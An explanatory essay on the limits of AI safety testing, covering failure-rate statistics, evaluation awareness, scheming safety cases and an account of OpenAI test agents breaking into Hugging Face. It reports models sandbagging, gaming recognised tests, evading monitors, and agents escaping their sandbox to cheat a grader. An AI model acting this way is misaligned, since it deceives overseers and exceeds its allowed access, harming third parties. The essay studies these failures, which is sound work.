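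The figure of 275 million miles also assumes that the cars kill nobody. If they killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, according to Kalra and Paddock. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars, and longer if the cars were safer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, but the 275 million figure does not depend on that distribution.

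Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. That figure also assumes a perfect record, and Google's cars had already been in two crashes with injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety for either deaths or injuries, and that regulators would have to decide under uncertainty and adapt as the technology developed. Regulators can do this with cars because they still have time to recall the rest after one fatal crash.

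### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these figures are best cases. They hold only if the tests are independent and resemble actual use, nobody changes the system afterwards, and the testers notice every failure. AI developers have trouble meeting each of these conditions.

Test results may not be independent. A tester might write 30 scenarios and rephrase each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends only on the scenario, the 3,000 passes carry no more information than 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to about one in ten. Failures in use may not be independent either. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so an average of 100 failures a day could mean about 100 every day, or almost none for a year and then tens of thousands at once.

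The second assumption is that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will encounter in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. With AI, differences between tests and use can easily push the true failure rate far above the limit calculated from the tests. Suppose a model passes 3 million tests, all in English, but 1% of its tasks in use are in a language the testers left out. If the model failed all of those tasks, its true failure rate would be one in 100, which is 10,000 times the limit that the tests seemed to support.

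A developer can allow for milder distribution shift by raising the upper limit. If no task is more than *k* times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the tests, so the limit becomes 3*k*/*n*. When *k* is 10, for example, 3 million tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate in use is at most one in 100,000. However, *k* is hard to know. A developer can compare the tests with last month's traffic, but customers may find uses for a new model that they never tried with the old one. No value of *k* is large enough to cover a task that the testers left out.

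Adversaries make this worse because they look for the inputs that fail. If one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's safeguards, random tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online, and from then on the failure rate depends on how many people copy it. An attacker can also keep repeating a request, since a model's answers vary between attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some queries led to a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. A tester who tried such a query once would almost certainly have recorded a pass.

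The third assumption fails whenever someone updates the system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no remedy except running the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Strictly, then, each update resets the count of clean tests to zero. AI developers usually carry the old evidence over, as Google's framework allows for versions without meaningful new capabilities.

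A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 models as people used them in ChatGPT. The typical rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions while they were in service.

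A passed test is evidence only if the grader would have recognised a failure. If graders catch one failure in ten, 3 million clean tests support a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000 rather than one in a million. Some failures are hard to see, such as a subtle security flaw in a program that otherwise works. Williams and colleagues used another AI model as the grader. To detect deception, this grader often relies on the reasoning that the tested model writes out before answering, and they warn that future models' reasoning may reveal less. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in use, and then more tests of the same sort would not show how it behaves in use.

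### Forecasting from near misses

A run of passed tests provides more information than the number of passes if the tester can measure how close each test came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use such measurements to forecast failures too rare to appear in the tests.

They start from the fact that a query the model refuses today may still produce a harmful answer on one attempt in a thousand. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it for every query in the test set. Then they look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. To make the growth easier to extrapolate, they convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). If *S* is the fraction of queries that score above some value *ψ*, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with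 record highs, suggests that for high scores

log *S* ≈ *aψ* + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 100. If the line holds, the worst query in 10,000 will produce one about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. Jones and colleagues also use the line to estimate the chance that at least one query in the whole deployment produces a harmful answer. This chance can be high even if every query is nearly safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

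In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were then checked against as many as 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

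Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. But an attacker would accept any useful answer. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from a small model and checked them for a key ingredient or step, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, though this experiment was smaller.

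They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid shutdown. The forecast of the highest chance of the model choosing that option was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when the model had not favoured that option in any of the tests, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

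The method corrects only for the difference in size between the tests and the deployment. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They think the line would extend to billions of queries, but they had no way to check.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user messages to a chatbot that the dataset marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low on the scale they used.

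In their analysis of the errors, random variation in the test set usually pushes the forecast slightly too high. If the true curve bends away from the straight line, the error can go either way. But if deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set happens to lack, the line describes only the other inputs, and the forecast can be far too low. A better forecasting method would not solve this when a model's behaviour on common inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones.

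Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast results on the second from results on the first, and train the model to make the forecast more accurate. The procedure ignores any change that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on new inputs. On the toxic messages, the typical improvement was about threefold.

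This clever idea treats predictability as something a developer can build in. However, the developer still has to choose a measure of risk in advance and collect training inputs that include the rare kinds. Both would be hard to do for a disaster that nobody has thought of.

Another approach is to oversample the inputs or outputs most likely to be harmful and then correct for the oversampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of this to a model's internal activity. It can give a precise estimate for a single rare event, whereas the straight line is used to forecast when failures will emerge as use grows. Schwarzer and Niekum worry that such methods cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

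### What tests do well

Tests are much better at refuting claims of safety than at establishing them. If a model fails once in 3,000 tests, it is hard to believe that it fails once in a million tasks, because a model that reliable would have only a 0.3% chance of failing at all in such a run. Tests also do not have to be representative to disprove a claim that a model never does something. Red-teamers look where they expect to find failures, so their results are a poor guide to everyday failure rates but a quick way to expose a false claim.

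Tests can also measure failures that are common enough to count. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts the bad replies. Because the conversations come from real use, the share of bad replies is a direct forecast of the rate after release. The sample leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files.

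The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later observed. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation also predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is barely better than chance. A developer who relies on difficult prompts alone may therefore learn how a model handles hard cases without learning whether customers will see more or less misbehaviour.

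For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed. The simulation gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation used real users' messages and the right model, but its software environment differed from the real one, which caused most of the error. When they compared simulations that differed only in which conversations they used, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5.

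Williams and colleagues do not claim that simulation can find the rarest failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including such a failure. They suggest oversampling riskier conversations, which would help if the failure can occur in conversations like those people have already had. But a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, and sampling old conversations will not reveal a failure that starts with a request nobody has had reason to make before.

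## When a model behaves differently because it is being tested

An AI model might behave better because it is being tested. The test reaches it as text, and text contains clues about where it came from. Engineers testing a bridge may choose the wrong load, but they don't have this problem, because a bridge carries a test load the same way it carries traffic. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that someone seems to have put there to test a particular behaviour.

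Training can make a model respond to clues that it is being tested, because a model that works out what the grader rewards will tend to score better than one that just does the task. If it does the same in a safety test, the result will depend partly on what it infers about the test. An inability argument fails if the model hid an ability, and a trustworthiness argument fails if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

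### Drawing out the full ability

A model can also perform below its full ability for innocent reasons, such as a confusing prompt or a missing tool. Elicitation is the effort to remove these obstacles. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) recommend using the best available scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. They also recommend that testers find and correct the model's mistakes over several rounds, and fine-tune it on correct solutions wherever these exist.

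In tests at Google DeepMind, described in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues put agents on a simulated computer where a setting in the agent's own software, such as a disabled database tool, blocked the task. The agents often failed because they never noticed the setting, but they succeeded far more often when the researchers told them how the settings worked. That help would have spoiled this test, which was meant to show whether a model notices such things unaided. In a test of what a criminal could do with a model, the same help would be fair, because the criminal can give it too.

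More computing time also helps, though unevenly. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that spends much longer on each answer, completed one of these tasks in 78% of attempts, compared with 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a task that required secrecy, Deep Think scored 65 out of 100 and Pro scored 18. But on another task, Pro succeeded in 35% of attempts and Deep Think in none, though the margin of error was wide.

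Fine-tuning on human examples can fail to reveal an ability, as Clymer and colleagues warned, and it can also hide one. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations. If all the training examples derive exact answers instead, the model will use simulations less.

The gap between a model's test score and its full ability is hard to estimate because nobody can observe that full ability directly. Researchers can extrapolate from how much better elicitation has raised scores in the past, or they can count partial successes. On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, several models failed all 50 attempts, which on its own is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7%. But most of them consistently found the information they needed and then failed to make full use of it. A model that gets this far needs a larger safety margin than one that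 never understands the task. Researchers can also train a model of known ability to hide that ability, then measure how much of it an elicitation technique recovers.

### Deliberate underperformance

AISI used models of this kind to study sandbagging. A model might sandbag to protect its own goals, but careless training could also cause sandbagging. For example, a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may hide it instead.

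*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a red team produced five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Each of these two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which showed that it still had the ability. The other three were benign, although the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had to find the sandbagging models without knowing the password.

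The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly judged all three benign models to be sandbagging and missed one of the sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

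Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. After fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models showed their full ability. Some benign models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer making an inability argument may not need that proof. If the training reliably brings out the full ability, the developer can use the score after training, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for the short term.

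It is less clear that this training would work on a frontier model. A model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals may be harder to train out of it than one that responds to a password. Balesni and colleagues add that a very capable model might be able to resist the training. In AISI's exercise, training on tasks other than those where the models were underperforming did not help, so testers need correct answers to the kind of task they are worried about. The blue team took its answers from Claude Opus 4.1, which was stronger than the models the team was testing, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to take answers from.

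In 2026, OpenAI found something similar in GPT-6 Astra, a model that nobody had deliberately trained to underperform. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's report. OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment.

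Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model does worse on tasks it judges dubious instead of openly refusing them. He may well be right, but a developer who relied on the lower score would still underestimate the model's ability by more than a third.

### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) used this measure and is the source of the fall in scheming that Feakins and colleagues cite. OpenAI, which partnered with Apollo on the study, reports that covert actions became about 30 times rarer in its o3 and o4-mini models.

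Mentions of testing also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini, according to the summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. When the researchers added or removed such remarks in the models' reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed. They therefore think that part of the improvement probably came from awareness of being tested. The size of that part is hard to estimate because the count misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

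The same study followed an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. This is worrying because developers could drop a safety technique that raised awareness, but they can hardly stop training models to be capable.

By 2026, developers were reporting much higher rates in their system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique, includes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools found signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

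OpenAI's models show no such steady rise, at least in what they write. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests or written about them less. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card for the newer model, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

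These percentages can't be compared across companies. Anthropic's 43% counts internal signs that affected a choice, while Apollo's 43% counts written remarks. The scenarios also differ, and an implausible scenario will produce more awareness than a realistic one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the measurements comparable. It supplies transcripts from real use and from the tests in current system cards, and measures both how reliably a model recognises tests and how easy each test is to recognise.

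### What recognition does to the result

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they had reason to think that someone was observing them. Other experiments found larger effects. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers in India told ten mostly older models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models followed a rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that someone might be monitoring.

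A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable models suggests that newer models may be more sensitive to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would have understated its cheating rate by a factor of about five.

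OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that a safety test can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. It compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real programming work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

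A model's success seems to have depended on what it guessed the test was for. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warnings for such instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

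A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by marking down every good result by a fixed amount. It would need to know whether the model's guess made the result better or worse, and by how much, and cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about either in the Mythos 5.2 card. An earlier system card, which Ivanov quotes, did report that inhibiting one internal sign of awareness moderately increased misbehaviour. OpenAI found that models that did better in its test also tended to do better in real use. Such a test can still help a developer choose between two models, but a safety case has to establish how often the chosen model will fail.

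### Arguments that allow for scheming

Balesni and colleagues designed their safety arguments for the case in which test results may be deceptive. They write the probability that a scheming model causes an unacceptable outcome as

P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme).

A developer can argue that any of these factors is small.

A developer can argue that a model cannot scheme by showing that it is incapable of the necessary reasoning. A scheming model would have to realise that someone with opposing goals has power over it, and then decide to play along, evade the oversight or change that person's goals. The argument assumes that the tests measure this reasoning and that the testers elicited all of it. It also assumes that a model without this ability won't cause the same harm in another way, for instance because someone has secretly trained it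 to insert faults into code. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought that frontier models were on the verge of such reasoning, but only in a form that was easy to oversee. The argument would be hard to make for the best models of 2026, because they often recognise tests without writing it down, and recognising a test is close to realising that someone has power over you, though it is not yet scheming.

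The developer might instead argue that the model could not do serious harm even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. This argument has the usual premises of an inability argument, but its list of dangerous abilities must also include those that matter most for scheming, such as sabotaging AI research. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, so nobody could argue that this model has none of the abilities on the list.

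To support a control argument, a red team plays the part of the scheming model and attacks the safeguards, and a judge decides whether the attacks are fair and whether the safeguards held. The main premise is that the red team is better at attacking the safeguards than the model would be. Balesni and colleagues found that plausible in 2024, partly because a red team can learn from failed attempts and knows the company's security procedures, but they knew of no reliable way to prove it. The red team must also have an incentive to find flaws even if they delay a release, and the safeguards must stay effective throughout deployment, which they cannot do if someone steals the weights. The premise about skill is weaker in 2026 because OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests.

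The developer's remaining option is to argue that the model could scheme but won't. Testers can set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to do something that a misaligned model would want, such as copying out its own weights. If the model never acts on these opportunities in a wide range of situations, this may be evidence that it has no such aims. However, the developer must show that the model did not hold back to look aligned, and that nothing in deployment is more likely to induce scheming than the honeypots were. Balesni and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had met these conditions, and models' growing awareness of being tested has made them harder to meet. They also suggest finding out which features of training lead to scheming and then avoiding them, but this would need a science that does not exist yet. In their view, a safety case could use arguments about alignment only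 as additional support.

### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

Phuong and colleagues turned the claim that a model cannot scheme effectively into something a developer could test. They argue that a misaligned model needs two abilities to cause severe harm. The first is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out its own circumstances and use them. The second is stealth at about the 95th percentile of humans, because ordinary workplace oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. A model that lacks either ability would be safe in this respect even if its goals were bad.

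The eleven blocked-settings tasks described above measure situational awareness, and five other tasks measure stealth. In one stealth task, the model helps a person choose between two job applicants while secretly steering that person towards the weaker one. The researchers told the models to be stealthy because they were testing ability, not inclination. A model passes a stealth task if it does better than the top half of the people who tried it, and an awareness task if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. The argument holds for a model that passes fewer than nine of the awareness tasks or fewer than four of the stealth tasks.

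None of the 2024 and 2025 models that Phuong and colleagues tested passed more than three awareness tasks or two stealth tasks. The margin on stealth is narrower than this suggests. Deep Think passed a stealth task that the other models failed, so together the models passed three of the five, and the researchers did not run the hiring task on Deep Think. OpenAI's o1 refused to do one task, which does not show whether it was capable of doing it.

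The comparison with employees is the most doubtful premise. In the hiring task, Gemini misled people at least as often as human saboteurs did, partly because it answered faster and people relied on it more. When the researchers slowed its replies, the rate of sabotage that succeeded without raising suspicion fell by 8 percentage points. Oversight that works on people may not work on a model with different strengths. Some of the human results came from only five people. Phuong and colleagues deliberately made their tests easier than real scheming, so a model that tried its hardest and failed would probably be incapable of scheming. But they did not check whether the models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or take measures to prevent it.

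Phuong and colleagues meant the result to cover only the models they tested and their immediate successors, so it no longer applies to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. A developer could rerun the tests, but Phuong and colleagues expected situational awareness to improve soon, so the argument would probably have to depend on the stealth tasks. A newer model that passed four of the stealth tasks would not necessarily be dangerous, but its developer would need a different argument.

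### Better tests and weaker models

Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy, and it should help. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports that in November 2026 Anthropic recommended simulated conversations that develop over many turns. However, OpenAI warns that a test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model could pass even a perfectly realistic honeypot. It might decide that the opportunity was not worth the risk, or misbehave so rarely that a test of ordinary length would miss it.

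Tests built from real usage avoid some signs of artificiality. The simulations by Williams and colleagues, for example, start from real conversations, although the model may still notice it is being tested if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. After an unreleased model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI turned the incidents into tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in deployment. This is good evidence that such tests reflect how the model behaves in real use. But a company can build them only from failures that it has already experienced, noticed and survived.

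Developers can also compare a model with weaker ones, which are less likely to be able to sandbag. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of models spaced evenly by general capability. If scores on dangerous tasks rise steadily and then drop or level off in a larger model, the developer should suspect sandbagging and investigate. This assumes that these abilities grow smoothly and that the models differ only in size and computing power. Commercial models usually differ in many other ways. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on some biological tests, and thezvi worries about sandbagging, but a change in training could equally explain the drop.

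Results from weaker models are less useful for predicting how a stronger one will choose to behave. GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks presented as safety research, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and nobody could have predicted Astra's behavior from Sol's results.

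## When learning from failure works and when it does not

If nobody can predict a new model's behaviour from the last one's, a developer might run the new model anyway, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Engineers made bridges, boilers and aircraft safe largely this way. A developer who plans to do the same with AI assumes the failures will be ones people can learn from.

### What trial and error needs

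In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets, but investigators could not find the cause. Engineers made dozens of changes to cover the causes they could think of, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up, killing 21 more people. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as flights would, until the metal failed from fatigue. Aircraft designers then knew to guard against fatigue caused by repeated changes in cabin pressure.

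Trial and error eventually worked because the failures met four conditions. They were visible, as airliner crashes are. They were survivable for the industry and its investigators, who could still act, though not for the people aboard. Investigators could eventually trace them to a cause. And they came more slowly than repairs, because the authorities could ground every Comet until someone understood the problem. The first repair failed because the engineers restarted flights before they had found the cause.

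A safety case that relies on fixing problems as they appear needs evidence that the next failure will meet all four conditions.

### How AI could break the conditions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that advanced AI may not meet these conditions. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages he sees. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this method, people rate a model's behaviour and training strengthens whatever they rated highly. This corrects the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they miss, even if the model is not clever or deceptive.

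A failure can also go unnoticed because nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works perfectly, and people worldwide build it before anyone thinks to ask whether it could easily become a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades, on a large scale, to reveal the harm.

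Trial and error also requires someone to recognise success. In an example Wentworth quotes from Paul Christiano, someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods and keep those that work. This is harder to do when helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good.

These examples show how learning from failure can break down, but not how often it will. Lead did enormous damage, but people eventually identified it and took it out of petrol. Wentworth's main conclusion is that researchers should prepare for the cases where trial and error doesn't work on AI, because humanity probably survives if it does. That may be good advice for researchers, but a developer with a model to release still has to show whether trial and error will work for that model.

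### The first attempt that has to work

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concentrates on survivability. His argument has roughly four premises:

- Above some level of capability, an AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone.
- Developers therefore have to do their training and testing below that level.
- Crossing it changes the conditions so much that some serious problems will appear only afterwards.
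- Nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone.

The developer's methods must therefore work on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He thinks people would probably solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited attempts, and he does not claim that weaker systems teach us nothing.

The last premise is true by definition. The first is much more doubtful, because how much harm a system can do depends on how clever it is, what it has access to, how many copies are running and who is defending against it, so there may be no single threshold. The second premise leaves out the possibility that a developer could run a dangerous system under restrictions strong enough to make its failures survivable. Yudkowsky doubts that restrictions would hold against anything much cleverer than its operators, but many systems below that level could still be dangerous.

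Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Yudkowsky supports it partly by guessing that the problem of an AI deliberately looking more aligned than it is appears about midway through the list of problems, so around half of the others will appear later. Someone could just as well expect most of them to appear earlier.

His other reason, which is harder to answer, is that an AI system that could overpower its programmers would have an option no weaker system had, and nobody can observe how a system responds to an option it has never had. Testers can fake the opportunity with a honeypot, but a capable model may detect that it is fake.

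Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain on the present course, but his argument matters to a safety case even if he is probably wrong. A 1% chance that the first serious failure will be both new and fatal would be ten times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example threshold.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually more capable models and learning from each before releasing the next. In an update before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) named this as one of the foundations of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Real use reveals faults that tests miss, such as the calculator hacking that was 21 times as common as OpenAI had forecast.

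OpenAI's policy does not rely on learning from failure for every risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes severe risks whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". If a model reaches the Critical level during development, OpenAI requires safeguards at that stage, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. In the meantime, they want governments to build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A request for a polite email doesn't show whether the email is part of a fraud, so email filters are a better place to stop the fraud than the model that writes the email. They also don't expect anyone to put an AI system in charge of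 important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

This is convincing for harms that depend on people adopting AI. It is less convincing for a system that gains access nobody gave it.

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that dangerous abilities arrive in steps, so a model will deceive people clumsily before it can do so expertly, and its developer will catch it and learn. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, explores whether developers could start with an AI that is more or less under control and carefully iterate towards one that is fully corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it. Although the paper is sympathetic to this approach, it warns that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

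### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Most of the agents involved in what followed used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

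Instead, the agents turned an internal software service into a message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

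Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers by cheating. But they had read that the grader would also check how they got each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in gained them nothing. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and a few refused to join.

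Staff had plenty of warning of the failure. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.

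By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. By then the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

As the defenders of iteration predict, the danger arrived in steps, over two months. OpenAI still missed its chance, partly because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Like the changes to the Comet after its first crash, their repair dealt with particular faults, but the agents kept searching for such faults and sharing them. The episode also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew of it.

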